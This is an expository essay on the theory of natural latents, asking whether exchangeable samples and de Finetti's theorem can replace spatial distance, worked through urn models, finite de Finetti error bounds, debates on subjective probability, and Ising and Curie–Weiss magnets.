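# Exchangeable samples and de Finetti's theorem in place of spatial distance

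## Why distance matters in the theory of natural latents

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that contains exactly the information that separate parts of a system share. The term comes from a theory of abstraction developed by John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, and David Lorell. The theory tries to explain why some concepts seem to exist in the world for anyone to discover. A person who knows no botany can sort a mixed bunch of tulips and sunflowers into two kinds after a quick look, but could hardly work out what counted as polite in Victorian society from a handful of examples. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses this contrast to introduce the subject.

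Most of the theory's standard examples are physical systems whose parts are regions of space or moments in time. A dataset, by contrast, is a list of samples, such as photographs, documents or coin flips, and no sample is near to or far from another. Whether samples can replace distant regions depends on what role those regions play in the theory.

### Abstraction as information at a distance

To abstract is to throw information away. An astronomer who predicts the path of the sun treats the other stars as points, because at such distances only a star's total mass and the position of its centre matter. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages on the chip, since nothing more than a few microns away depends on them except through the numbers they encode. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* draws a general rule from such cases: a good summary of one piece of the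 world keeps what is relevant to things "far away" and drops the rest. In symbols, a summary f(X) of a variable X is good enough if

P[far variables | X] = P[far variables | f(X)],

that is, if someone who knows only the summary predicts the distant variables as well as someone who knows X in full. Which variables count as nearby depends on the application. They may be neighbours in space or time, or neighbours in a graph of which variables influence which.

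A container of gas near equilibrium is an example. The full state of a small chunk of the gas is the position and velocity of every molecule in it, on the order of 10¹⁹ molecules for a cubic centimetre of air. Nearly all of that detail is useless for predicting another small chunk at the opposite end of the container, because collisions scramble it long before any influence could cross. If the gas sits in a piston, so that its volume, heat and contents can all change, measuring one chunk still reveals the temperature, the pressure and the number of molecules per unit volume in the other. The ideal gas law determines any one of these from the other two, so temperature and pressure are enough, and the rest of the first chunk's state adds almost nothing.

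This works only because the distance between the chunks removes local effects. Two chunks that touch share more than temperature and pressure, because molecules move from one to the other and a momentary crowding on one side of the boundary spills over to the other.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth described a general form of the result, which he calls the telephone theorem. In a world where things interact directly only with their neighbours, information about a region stays relevant far away only if it passes from place to place almost perfectly, and noise destroys the rest.

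In the interview, Wentworth defines "far away" by a nested series of Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables that every influence between the inside and the outside must cross, like a shell around a point. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that such shells can be packed tightly or loosely, so they do not distinguish three units of distance from ten. Wentworth agreed, and added that the theorem is not about distance as such. So the physical version of the theory already made little use of length in metres, and needed a way to express that two parts have no direct influence on each other.

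A related essay, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, moves further from geometry. Every small patch of metal in a turning gear reveals the gear's rotation speed, which helps predict the motion of every other patch. The essay describes a good abstraction as information that turns up in many places, and argues that this is equivalent to describing it in terms of distance. Later work on natural latents builds on this idea of shared information.

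### Probability and information in bits

The exact definitions use four ideas from probability, all of which a field of flowers can illustrate. Suppose half the plants are tulips, which are short and reddish, and half are sunflowers, which are tall and yellowish. A botanist sorts the plants into ten height classes and ten colour classes. The five short classes occur only with the five reddish ones, the five tall classes occur only with the five yellowish ones, and all the combinations that occur are equally common.

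A *probability distribution* gives the probability of each possible value of a variable. The distribution of species in this field is half tulip and half sunflower.

The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain X is. The sum runs over the possible values of X. The species has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. The height class has ten equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

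*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y. Learning a plant's colour rules out five of the ten height classes, so the uncertainty about height falls from 3.32 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The mutual information between height and colour is therefore exactly 1 bit.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not help predict the other. Among the tulips alone, colour does not help predict height. The mutual information between height and colour is 1 bit, but it is zero given the species.

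### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

The species in this example is a *latent variable*, or latent for short. The botanist measures height and colour, and infers the species to explain why the two go together. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent Λ (capital lambda) natural if it satisfies two conditions with respect to the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system.

The condition of *mediation* holds if the parts are independent of one another given the latent:

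P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ].

Λ must then account for all the information that two parts share. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and the error is the divergence, in bits, between the true joint distribution and the one that the product implies. For two parts, this error equals their mutual information given Λ.

Mediation alone is cheap. A complete copy of one chunk of gas, down to the last molecule, mediates perfectly between that chunk and any other, since an observer who holds the copy has nothing left to learn from the original. But nobody would call the copy an abstraction. *Redundancy* excludes such bloated latents by requiring that an observer can recover Λ from the parts separately. In its strong form, any single part is enough:

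H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i,

where ε is the permitted error in bits. In its weak form, an observer must be able to recover Λ from all the parts together with any one of them left out. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives an example of each. A thermometer in any one part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole bucket, which is strong redundancy. With a die of unknown bias, 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1,000 rolls, so the bias is weakly redundant over the rolls. It is far from strongly redundant, because a single roll says very little about the bias.

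Redundancy alone is also easy to satisfy. One bit that records whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C can be read from any chunk, but it leaves most of what the chunks share unexplained. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or to within a stated error. Mediation ensures that it contains all the shared information, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. The species of a flower satisfies both conditions exactly over the two parts "height" and "colour". If one plant in a hundred of each species had the other species' colour, independently of height, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the species would remain after seeing the colour, and the species would be a natural latent to within that error.

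Strong redundancy, which demands near-certainty about Λ, is too strict for a continuous quantity such as the bias of a die, because no finite number of rolls determines it exactly. Weak redundancy measures only how much the other parts could still add about Λ once an observer knows one part. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* both use the weak version. The second paper includes a numerical test on normally distributed variables with a known latent, in which mediation held to within rounding error, weak redundancy failed by only 0.03 bits, and strong redundancy failed by 2.14 bits. Any claim that a dataset has a natural latent therefore needs to name the standard, since a variable can be an excellent natural latent by one and a poor one by the other.

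Temperature and pressure together satisfy both conditions over distant chunks of the gas in the piston, even in the strong form. If one chunk gives a reading of 10 °C, the probability that another gives 20 °C is practically zero.

Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the system is divided into parts. *Natural Latents the Concepts* describes two pistons that push against each other and contain different gases at different temperatures. Near equilibrium their pressures are equal, so pressure is a natural latent across the two pistons. Temperature and pressure together are a natural latent only over chunks inside the same piston.

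### Translation between observers

Such variables are useful mainly because they could let two observers with different models understand each other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice, who explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Their predictions agree, but this alone doesn't guarantee that anything inside Bob's network corresponds to what Alice calls the bias. Wentworth and Lorell trace this indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

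The result on natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, that they agree on what the two parts are, and that Bob's latent mediates between those parts, as Alice's does. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so natural latents are unique up to relabelling. In the flower field, Alice may speak of tulips and sunflowers and Bob of "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour, but their categories still match up to a small error.

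Natural latents appeal to AI researchers because they could help people interpret what a network represents and specify goals in terms of things they care about, such as friends or trees, instead of the underlying physics. If a person's concept is a natural latent, then a network that predicts the same things, and has an internal variable that mediates between the same parts, must encode that concept somewhere.

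Another argument comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for deciding which ones contain a dog. A learner who chose among all these rules by brute force would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people need only one to five. *Natural Latents the Concepts* infers that learners do nearly all the work of finding the concept before they hear the word, by noticing patterns that other learners also notice.

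The arithmetic shows that learners start from a very short list of candidate concepts. It is harder to establish that natural latents make up that list. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth split his "natural abstraction hypothesis" into three parts: many kinds of mind converge on similar abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they come mostly from information relevant at a distance. His theorems at that time concerned the third part, and he said the mathematics did not yet address which minds would converge.

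### When the parts have no positions

All of this requires a division into parts that both observers accept. In physical space, finding one takes almost no work. A commenter on *Natural Latents the Math* argues that because an agent's sensors sit in particular places, locality in space and time "mostly nails down" a starting point for the division. Two people looking at a gas will both think of it as made up of regions.

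The pixels within a photograph have positions, but the photographs in a dataset have none relative to one another, and the order in which a folder lists them is usually arbitrary. The theory needs either another meaning for "far apart" here or a way to do without it.

Wentworth and Lorell write that they typically picture the two parts as separated in time or space, "but the math will not require that assumption". The definitions of mediation and redundancy do not refer to position or length, and in the flower field, height and colour are two measurements of the same plant. The theorems describe what follows when a latent satisfies the conditions for some choice of parts, but they do not guarantee that such a latent exists. In the gas, collisions wipe out the details and leave temperature and pressure as the latent, whereas no comparable process acts between two photographs.

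The proposal is to treat the samples as the parts. Work on natural latents already does this in some examples. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* treats the first hundred rolls of a die as one part and the next hundred as another, and *Natural Latents the Concepts* does the same with large random sets of dogs. Both use a *block*, a large group of samples that counts as a single part, because one sample seldom reveals what all of them share. The die's bias, or the general properties of dogs, then plays the role that temperature plays in the gas.

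The substitution works only if the samples are independent given that shared variable and each block is large enough to reveal it. For the independence, we can use de Finetti's theorem, which concerns sequences whose probability stays the same when their terms are reordered.

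## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A finite sequence of random variables is *exchangeable* if reordering its terms doesn't change their joint distribution. For three coin flips, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads must be equally likely, but they need not be as likely as three heads. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n terms are exchangeable for every n.

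Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips has the same probabilities as picking a coin at random from a collection with different biases and then flipping that coin forever. Given the bias, the flips are independent. So if the samples of a dataset belong to such a sequence, a latent variable accounts for all the dependence between them, and it exists regardless of any distance between them.

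### Exchangeable but dependent

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors makes no difference. The converse is false. nLab's *de Finetti's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown. Its flips are exchangeable but not independent, because a run of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads and so raises the probability of another head. The run would not change that probability for someone who already knew the bias.

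An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya makes the difference easy to calculate. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another ball of the same colour. Two reds and one black can come out in three orders:

P(red, red, black) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12,

P(red, black, red) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12,

P(black, red, red) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

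The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, since the urn gains one ball per step. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the reds and 1 for the black, and changing the order only rearranges them. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with r reds has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order.

The draws are therefore exchangeable but not independent. The second ball is red with probability 1/2, but with probability 2/3 if the first was red. Three reds in a row has probability 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row with a fair coin.

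Suppose a coin replaces the urn, and its probability p of landing on red is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of two reds followed by a black is the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p, which is ∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of three reds is ∫₀¹ p³ dp = 1/4. Both match the urn, as does the probability of every other sequence of any length, because the integral of pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ is also r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. It is therefore impossible to tell from a record of the colours, however long, which device produced it.

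The proportion of red balls in the urn fluctuates at first and then settles down, near 0.9 in one run and near 0.3 in another. This limit plays the role of p, but unlike a coin's bias, it is largely determined by the early draws. De Finetti's latent variable is a way of describing the probabilities and need not be a physical cause of the samples.

Other collections of coins lead to other exchangeable sequences. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) describes choosing one of two coins with equal probability and flipping it repeatedly, where one coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. The first flip is heads with probability 50%. After one head, the probability of another is 62.5%. After three heads in a row it is about 73%, and it never exceeds 75%. In Pólya's urn, three reds in a row raise the probability of a fourth to 80%, and a long enough run brings it arbitrarily close to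 100%.

### The theorem for coins and for other samples

Let X₁, X₂, … be an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. De Finetti's theorem is that exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies

P[X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ] = ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dμ(p)

for every n and every sequence x₁, …, xₙ with r ones. The integral is a weighted average over coins, and μ supplies the weights. For Pólya's urn, μ is uniform. For the pair of coins above, it puts half its weight on 0.25 and half on 0.75. Any such average is itself exchangeable, so the infinite exchangeable sequences are exactly the mixtures of i.i.d. sequences.

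If the samples have more than two possible values, as photographs do, one number p is no longer enough. A whole probability distribution Q over the possible samples takes its place:

P[X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ] = ∫ Q(A₁) × … × Q(Aₙ) dμ(Q)

for any sets A₁, …, Aₙ of possible samples. The process picks Q at random according to μ, and then draws every sample independently from Q. The randomly chosen Q is the *directing distribution*. For coin flips, it amounts to the bias of the coin.

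According to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), the binary theorem dates to 1929, and de Finetti extended it to real numbers in 1937. In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved a version for compact Hausdorff spaces, a broad class of sets with a notion of nearness among their elements. Lester Dubins and David Freedman later found that the theorem can fail without some structure of this kind, as Kerns and Székely (2006) recount in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. The exception doesn't affect digital images or documents of limited length, which have only finitely many possible values.

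In the general version, μ is a distribution over all possible distributions. The economist Dale Poirier, in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010), thinks this makes the theorem "of questionable pragmatic value" on its own, because it is hard to say how plausible one finds each Q. Stronger symmetries narrow the choice. Suppose the joint probability of a sequence of measurements stays the same under every rotation of the coordinate axes, of which reordering is a special case. Then the directing distribution must be a normal distribution centred on zero, with only its variance unknown. The number of past samples and the sum of their squares contain all the information those samples give about future ones.

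### A proof through urns

Given that exactly r of n exchangeable draws are red and the rest are black, every arrangement of the colors is equally likely. Drawing all the balls without replacement from an urn of r red and n − r black balls gives the same distribution. An exchangeable sequence of length n is therefore a mixture of urns. One can generate it by picking r at random, with the probability that the sequence contains r reds, and then emptying the corresponding urn one ball at a time. The result is exact for every finite n.

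When k is much smaller than n, drawing the first k balls hardly changes the proportions in the urn, so it makes little difference whether each ball goes back. If half the balls are red, two draws with replacement are both red with probability 0.25. Without replacement, the probability is 0.222 for an urn of 10 balls, 0.2475 for 100 and 0.249975 for 10,000. Draws with replacement are i.i.d., and each is red with probability r/n. The first k draws are therefore approximately a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

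Now keep k fixed and let n grow. The error from ignoring replacement vanishes, and the proportion of reds converges. To see the convergence, let σ² be the variance of each draw and c the covariance of each pair. The average squared difference between the proportion after n draws and the proportion after m draws, with m larger than n, is

(σ² − c)(1/n − 1/m),

which shrinks to zero as n increases. In Pólya's urn σ² is 1/4 and c is 1/12, so the proportions after 100 and after 10,000 draws typically differ by about 0.04. The distribution of the limiting proportion is μ, and the formula of the theorem follows for every k.

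Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021) carry out this argument for coin flips in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*. They bound the mutual information between the first k draws given the total number of ones. Their second proof, in *Information in probability* (2022), connects the theorem with the principle from statistical mechanics that a few particles in a large system behave almost independently when the system's total energy is fixed. In the proof, the proportions of the different values correspond to the total energy.

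### One red ball and one black ball

The exact theorem fails for finite sequences. The standard counterexample, due to Persi Diaconis, is an urn with one red and one black ball from which someone draws both without replacement. The orders red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. If it were a mixture of coins, the probability of two reds, ∫p² dμ(p), would be zero, so μ would put all its weight on coins that never land on red. But the probability of two blacks is also zero, so μ would also have to put all its weight on coins that always land on red, and no μ can satisfy both conditions.

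Kerns and Székely give a general reason. In a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, the covariance between two samples equals the variance of the directing distribution's mean, so it cannot be negative. The two balls drawn without replacement have a correlation of −1, so their joint distribution cannot be such a mixture.

The two draws could not begin a longer exchangeable sequence, because a third draw would have to differ in colour from both, and there are only two colours. More generally, N exchangeable variables cannot have a correlation below −1/(N − 1), because the variance of their sum would then be negative. A correlation of −0.01 is therefore possible for at most 101 variables, and an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot have a negative correlation.

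Kerns and Székely also prove that every finite exchangeable sequence has an exact mixture formula if the weights may be negative. For the two balls, the fair coin has weight 2, and the coins that always or never land on red have weight −1/2 each. The probability of two reds is then 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as it should be. But nobody can pick a coin with probability −1/2, so the formula does not provide a latent variable that an observer could be uncertain about or infer.

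### How close a finite dataset comes

Every real dataset is finite. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) describes one way to keep the exact theorem, which is to assume that the data come from a stream that could go on forever and that every initial stretch of it is exchangeable. Without that assumption, we need to know how far the first k of n exchangeable samples can be from a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

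Diaconis and Freedman answered this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Take any event that depends only on the first k samples, and compare its true probability with its probability under the closest mixture. If each sample has c possible values, the two differ by at most ck/n. If c is infinite or very large, they differ by at most k(k − 1)/(2n). (The paper gives both figures at double this size, because it defines distance as twice the largest difference in probability.)

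For the first 10 of 10,000 coin flips, the first bound gives 0.002, and for the first 100 it gives 0.02. For photographs c is astronomically large, so only the second bound is useful. With a million photographs, it gives 0.005 for the first 100 and about 0.5 for the first 1,000, which is too large to be of much use. For the second bound to be useful, the number of samples under study has to be well below the square root of the dataset's size.

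This rate is the best possible. If k balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of n balls with different numbers, no number can come up twice, but any mixture of i.i.d. draws allows repeats. The closest mixture is k rolls of a fair n-sided die, and its distance from the true distribution is the probability that the rolls contain a repeat. With n = 365 and k = 23, this is the birthday problem, and the probability is 0.507, compared with a bound of 0.69. The rate k/n for samples with few possible values is also the best possible. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026), which extends such results to quantum systems, lists both rates as tight.

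More recent work measures the error by relative entropy, the same divergence that defines the mediation error of a latent. This measure is stricter, because a small divergence guarantees a small difference in the probability of every event, but small differences in probability don't guarantee a small divergence. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis proved the first bound of this kind in 2021, for binary samples. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2024), by Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, covers any finite or countable set of values, with a bound proportional to the entropy H(X₁) of a single sample. *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024), by Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, gives the best possible rate for samples with c possible values. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024), by the same three, removes all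 assumptions about the possible values. The formulas use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The last column gives the bound for the first 10 of 10,000 flips that are heads half the time on average.

| Work | Possible values of a sample | Bound in nats | Example, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis | two | 5k² ln n / (n − k) | 0.67 |
| Berta and colleagues | finite or countable | k(k − 1) H(X₁) / (2(n − k + 1)) | 0.0045 |
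| *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* | c values | (c − 1)k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)) | 0.00000065 |
| Gavalakis and colleagues | any | k(k − 1) / (2(n − k + 1)) | 0.0065 |

For coin flips, the bound for c values is far smaller than the others. It implies that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.0005, about a quarter of what Diaconis and Freedman's bound allows. For photographs, this bound is useless because c is enormous, and the bound of Berta and colleagues is useless because the entropy of one photograph may be millions of bits. The bound in the last line of the table still works, giving 0.007 bits for the first 100 of a million photographs.

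Two of these proofs also identify the latent variable. Gavalakis and colleagues condition on the proportions of the different values among all n samples, then average the divergence between draws without and with replacement. This average is exactly the mediation error when the proportions are the latent. For the urn with one red and one black ball, the error is exactly 1 bit, because the proportions are known in advance and the first ball still determines the second.

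Berta and colleagues use a group of the samples after the first k as the latent. The first k samples contain at most H(X₁) of information each, which limits how much information they can contain about all the others together. Since the samples are interchangeable, the others all have the same relation to the first k. As an observer sees more of them, the information that the next one adds about the first k must on average become small. At some point, the first k samples are almost independent of one another, given what the observer has already seen.

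For photographs, a small error bound of this kind does not by itself show that the photographs have a simple concept in common. If almost no photograph occurs twice, the proportions of the different values among a million photographs amount to an unordered list of the photographs. This latent mediates for the same reason that a full copy of a chunk of gas does.

### The limit of observed frequencies

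In the theorem's formula, the directing distribution is chosen at random before any samples are drawn. The proof through urns shows that it is also the limit of the frequencies in the data. For coin flips, this limit is the long-run proportion of ones. For real-valued samples, it is the limit of the *empirical distribution*, which gives each observed value a probability equal to its share of the samples so far. The directing distribution can therefore be calculated from the whole infinite sequence.

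The law of large numbers makes the directing distribution unique. Suppose the flips in an infinite sequence are i.i.d. given either of two hidden biases. The proportion of ones then converges to each bias, so the two biases are equal with probability 1.

The weights μ are also unique. The probability that the first k flips are all ones equals the average of pᵏ under μ, and these averages for all k determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. In Pólya's urn, the probability that the first k draws are all red is 1/(k + 1), and the uniform distribution is the only one with these averages.

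For a finite sequence this argument breaks down, even when the sequence is an exact mixture. For example, we can pick at random one of two coins, which land on red with probabilities of about 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly 1/2 ± 1/√12), and flip it repeatedly. The first three flips have the same probabilities as three draws from Pólya's urn, which are 1/4 for three reds and 1/12 for each order of two reds and a black. The probabilities differ only from the fourth flip, with four reds having a probability of 0.2 in the urn and about 0.194 with the coins. The probabilities of three draws therefore don't determine whether the latent takes two values or a continuum of them.

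### Exchangeability as a judgement

Exchangeability is a property of a probability distribution, and the probabilities may be one person's beliefs. Someone watching a long series of coin flips may see no reason to treat the tenth flip differently from the ninetieth. Someone who knows that the dealer changed coins after the fiftieth flip would not judge the same series exchangeable.

Poirier defends the *subjectivist* view that all probabilities are degrees of belief. De Finetti also held this view and summed it up as "Probability does not exist." On this view, judging a sequence exchangeable means admitting that one has no information to tell its members apart. Poirier quotes a textbook in which Andrew Gelman and others write that people who know less about a problem can claim exchangeability more confidently.

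Subjectivists value the theorem because it starts only from beliefs about observable things. Someone who considers a series of flips exchangeable must reason as if there were a coin with an unknown bias and a prior distribution over that bias. The prior follows from the theorem and is not an extra assumption. *Modelling*, a chapter of a textbook by Bernardo and Smith, derives the usual statistical notions of parameters, random samples and likelihoods from such judgements. Poirier calls the bias itself a "mathematical fiction". Anyone who judges the flips exchangeable must also believe that they have a long-run frequency, though the physical flips may not have one.

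People who agree that a sequence is exchangeable can still disagree about μ, and so make different predictions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flips have come up heads. Someone who started with a uniform μ now expects heads with probability 0.6. Someone who started with only the 75% and 25% coins is almost sure that the coin is the 75% one, and expects heads with probability 0.75. The theorem on natural latents requires two observers who make the same predictions, so agreeing on exchangeability is not enough.

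The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that a rational person should hold exchangeable beliefs. In a 2025 blog post, *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he imagines that the first 20 flips are HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would bet on heads next, because the flips seem to follow a pattern. The sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also contains ten heads and ten tails, but gives no reason to favour either side. An exchangeable belief must give heads the same probability after both sequences, and with a uniform μ that probability is 1/2.

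Even a tiny prior probability for a pattern is enough to break the symmetry. Suppose an observer gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads, and otherwise believes the flips come from a coin with uniform μ. Such a coin produces this series of 20 flips about once in 3.9 million attempts. After seeing it, the observer should give the alternating hypothesis a probability of about 80% and heads on the next flip about 90%. So Schwarz is right that the beliefs of any observer who takes such patterns seriously at all will not be exchangeable. He adds that weaker symmetries, such as invariance under shifts in time, fail for the same reason.

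Schwarz also suggests a way to repair de Finetti's account. The observer sets aside a finite list of patterned sequences, such as strict alternation, and keeps a separate degree of belief in each. He argues that the observer's remaining beliefs still form a mixture of i.i.d. processes, since such a mixture already gives each patterned sequence probability zero. This is not quite true of "heads for ever", which has a positive probability if the observer thinks the coin may have two heads.

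Schwarz believes that the remainder, although a mixture, is not strictly exchangeable, because it excludes some patterned sequences but not their reorderings. This doesn't seem to be a problem, because removing sequences with a total probability of zero doesn't change any other probability. If the remainder is a mixture of i.i.d. processes, it is therefore exchangeable too. The observer then has a small set of rigid hypotheses alongside an ordinary exchangeable belief, and uses the data to decide between them.

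Subjectivists need not claim that everyone ought to hold exchangeable beliefs. Poirier requires only *coherence*, which means that no set of bets accepted at a person's probabilities would guarantee them a loss. He treats exchangeability as a further restriction that others may or may not find compelling. Schwarz's observer is coherent, and so meets Poirier's requirement. The objection is more serious for stronger readings of the theorem, such as Costa's (2025) *From exchangeability to rational belief*, which presents the theorem as a principle of rational inference. It also bears on the idea that talk of chance only expresses one's own symmetrical beliefs, since Schwarz doubts that rational people have such beliefs.

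In practice the dispute depends on whether the order of the samples could contain information. Coin flips happen in sequence, and a machine or a cheat could produce a pattern in that sequence. Thoroughly shuffling a dataset removes any pattern in its original order, so even Schwarz's observer would have no reason to look for one in the positions of the samples.

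## Can conditional independence do the work of distance?

The case for replacing distant regions with samples is a short argument:

1. In a physical system, distance makes the parts independent of one another given a summary, and it supplies several parts that each reveal the summary.
2. In a dataset, exchangeability makes the samples independent given the directing distribution, and a large number of samples reveals that distribution.
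3. The theory of natural latents therefore doesn't need spatial distance.

The argument is mostly right, but it credits distance with too much in the physical case and exchangeability with too much in a dataset.

### What distance contributes

A result that Wentworth calls the lightcone theorem shows how distance produces independence. Suppose each site in a long row has a next state that depends only on its own present state, those of its two neighbours and some fresh noise. After T steps, a site can depend only on noise that arose within a distance of T. Two sites more than 2T apart therefore share no noise, so they are independent given the starting state of the whole row.

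Distance matters here because influence travels at a limited speed. Any other barrier to shared influence works just as well. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Alice draws random purple and green lines, then sends Bob a copy without the purple lines, and Bob adds random purple lines to it. The two pictures are independent given the green lines, and anyone can read the green lines off either picture, so the green lines are an exact natural latent regardless of the distance between the pictures.

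Distance contributes much less to the other requirement, that each part reveals the summary. A chunk of gas reveals the temperature because it contains an enormous number of molecules and because a gas near equilibrium has the same temperature everywhere. Moving the chunks further apart doesn't help. If someone heats one end of the container, the temperatures of distant chunks differ most. The parts can even be in the same place, as with the states of an isolated gas at two widely separated times. There the natural latent is the energy, which an observer can calculate from either state because energy is conserved.

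So a substitute for distance only has to supply independence. Something else, such as equilibrium or a conservation law, must make the parts alike. In a dataset, the samples are alike because they all come from the same directing distribution.

### A magnet on a grid

Distance is indispensable in the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet. Each site of a large square grid holds a tiny magnet, or *spin*, that points up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(β(A − D)), where A is the number of neighbouring pairs that are aligned, D is the number that differ, and β is the inverse of the temperature in suitable units. When the magnet is cold, β is large and neighbouring spins strongly tend to align.

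These spins are not exchangeable. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 pairs of neighbours. If the left half points up and the right half down, 4 pairs have opposite spins, while in a checkerboard all 24 do. Both patterns have eight spins up and eight down, so each is a reordering of the other, but at β = 0.5 the first is about 485 million (e²⁰) times as probable.

If each spin counts as a part, the grid has no natural latent. An observer who sees one spin learns only its direction. Knowing that direction doesn't make the other spins independent of one another, and the other spins don't determine it.

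Large chunks that lie far apart do have a natural latent, which depends on the temperature. In a hot magnet, distant chunks are almost independent, so the latent is "empty". In a cold magnet, most of the grid settles into one direction. Distant chunks are independent given that direction, and any one large chunk reveals it. For Wentworth and Lorell, the defining feature of a phase change is that the set of variables that are natural latents changes, as well as their values.

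### A magnet without distance

Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Lattice Systems*, describe the Curie–Weiss model as the mean-field version of the Ising model. Every spin interacts equally with every other, so no two spins are near or far. With n spins σ₁, …, σₙ and their sum S, the probability of a configuration is

P(σ₁, …, σₙ) ∝ exp(βS²/2n).

Reordering the spins leaves S unchanged, so they are exchangeable. This alone doesn't make them a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as the urn with two balls showed. But Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2006) prove that the mixture exists in *Statistical Mechanical Systems on Complete Graphs, Infinite Exchangeability, Finite Extensions*, using a technique that goes back to Mark Kac.

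The proof starts from the bell curve. Since ax − x²/2 = a²/2 − (x − a)²/2, integrating over x gives

exp(a²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(ax − x²/2) dx.

Now set a = S√(β/n) and x = m√(βn):

exp(βS²/2n) = √(βn/2π) ∫ exp(−βnm²/2) exp(βmS) dm.

The left side contains S², which ties every spin to every other. On the right, S appears only in exp(βmS), which is the product of exp(βmσ₁), …, exp(βmσₙ). Given m, the spins are therefore independent. Each points up with probability e^(βm)/(e^(βm) + e^(−βm)), and its average value is tanh(βm). The variable m acts like a magnetic field that is the same for every spin, and its own probability density, which we get by summing over all configurations, is proportional to

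[exp(−βm²/2) × 2 cosh(βm)]ⁿ.

The formula is exact for any number of spins. Liggett and colleagues prove the same for the Potts model, whose spins have several possible colours, and the Heisenberg model, whose spins point anywhere on a sphere, with a vector in place of m. The formula also defines an infinite exchangeable sequence that begins with the n spins, but this sequence is generally not a larger magnet of the same kind. Except when n is small, picking n spins from a larger Curie–Weiss magnet usually doesn't reproduce the n-spin magnet, whatever the larger magnet's temperature.

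For large n, the nth power concentrates the field m near the values where the bracket is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = tanh(βm).

A physics textbook on LibreTexts gives the same equation as an approximation for the grid, with 2Jd/T in place of β, where J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, d is the number of dimensions and T is the temperature. Zero is the only solution when β is at most 1, but when β is above 1 there are two more solutions, equal in size and opposite in sign, and the field concentrates at these two.

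With 10,000 spins at β = 0.5, which is above the critical temperature, the field is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 2/√n, or 0.02. It typically moves each spin's probability of pointing up from 50% to about 50.5% or 49.5%, and the correlation between two spins is about 0.0001. The mutual information between two blocks of 100 spins is about 0.00007 bits. As in the hot grid, the empty latent is natural to within a tiny error.

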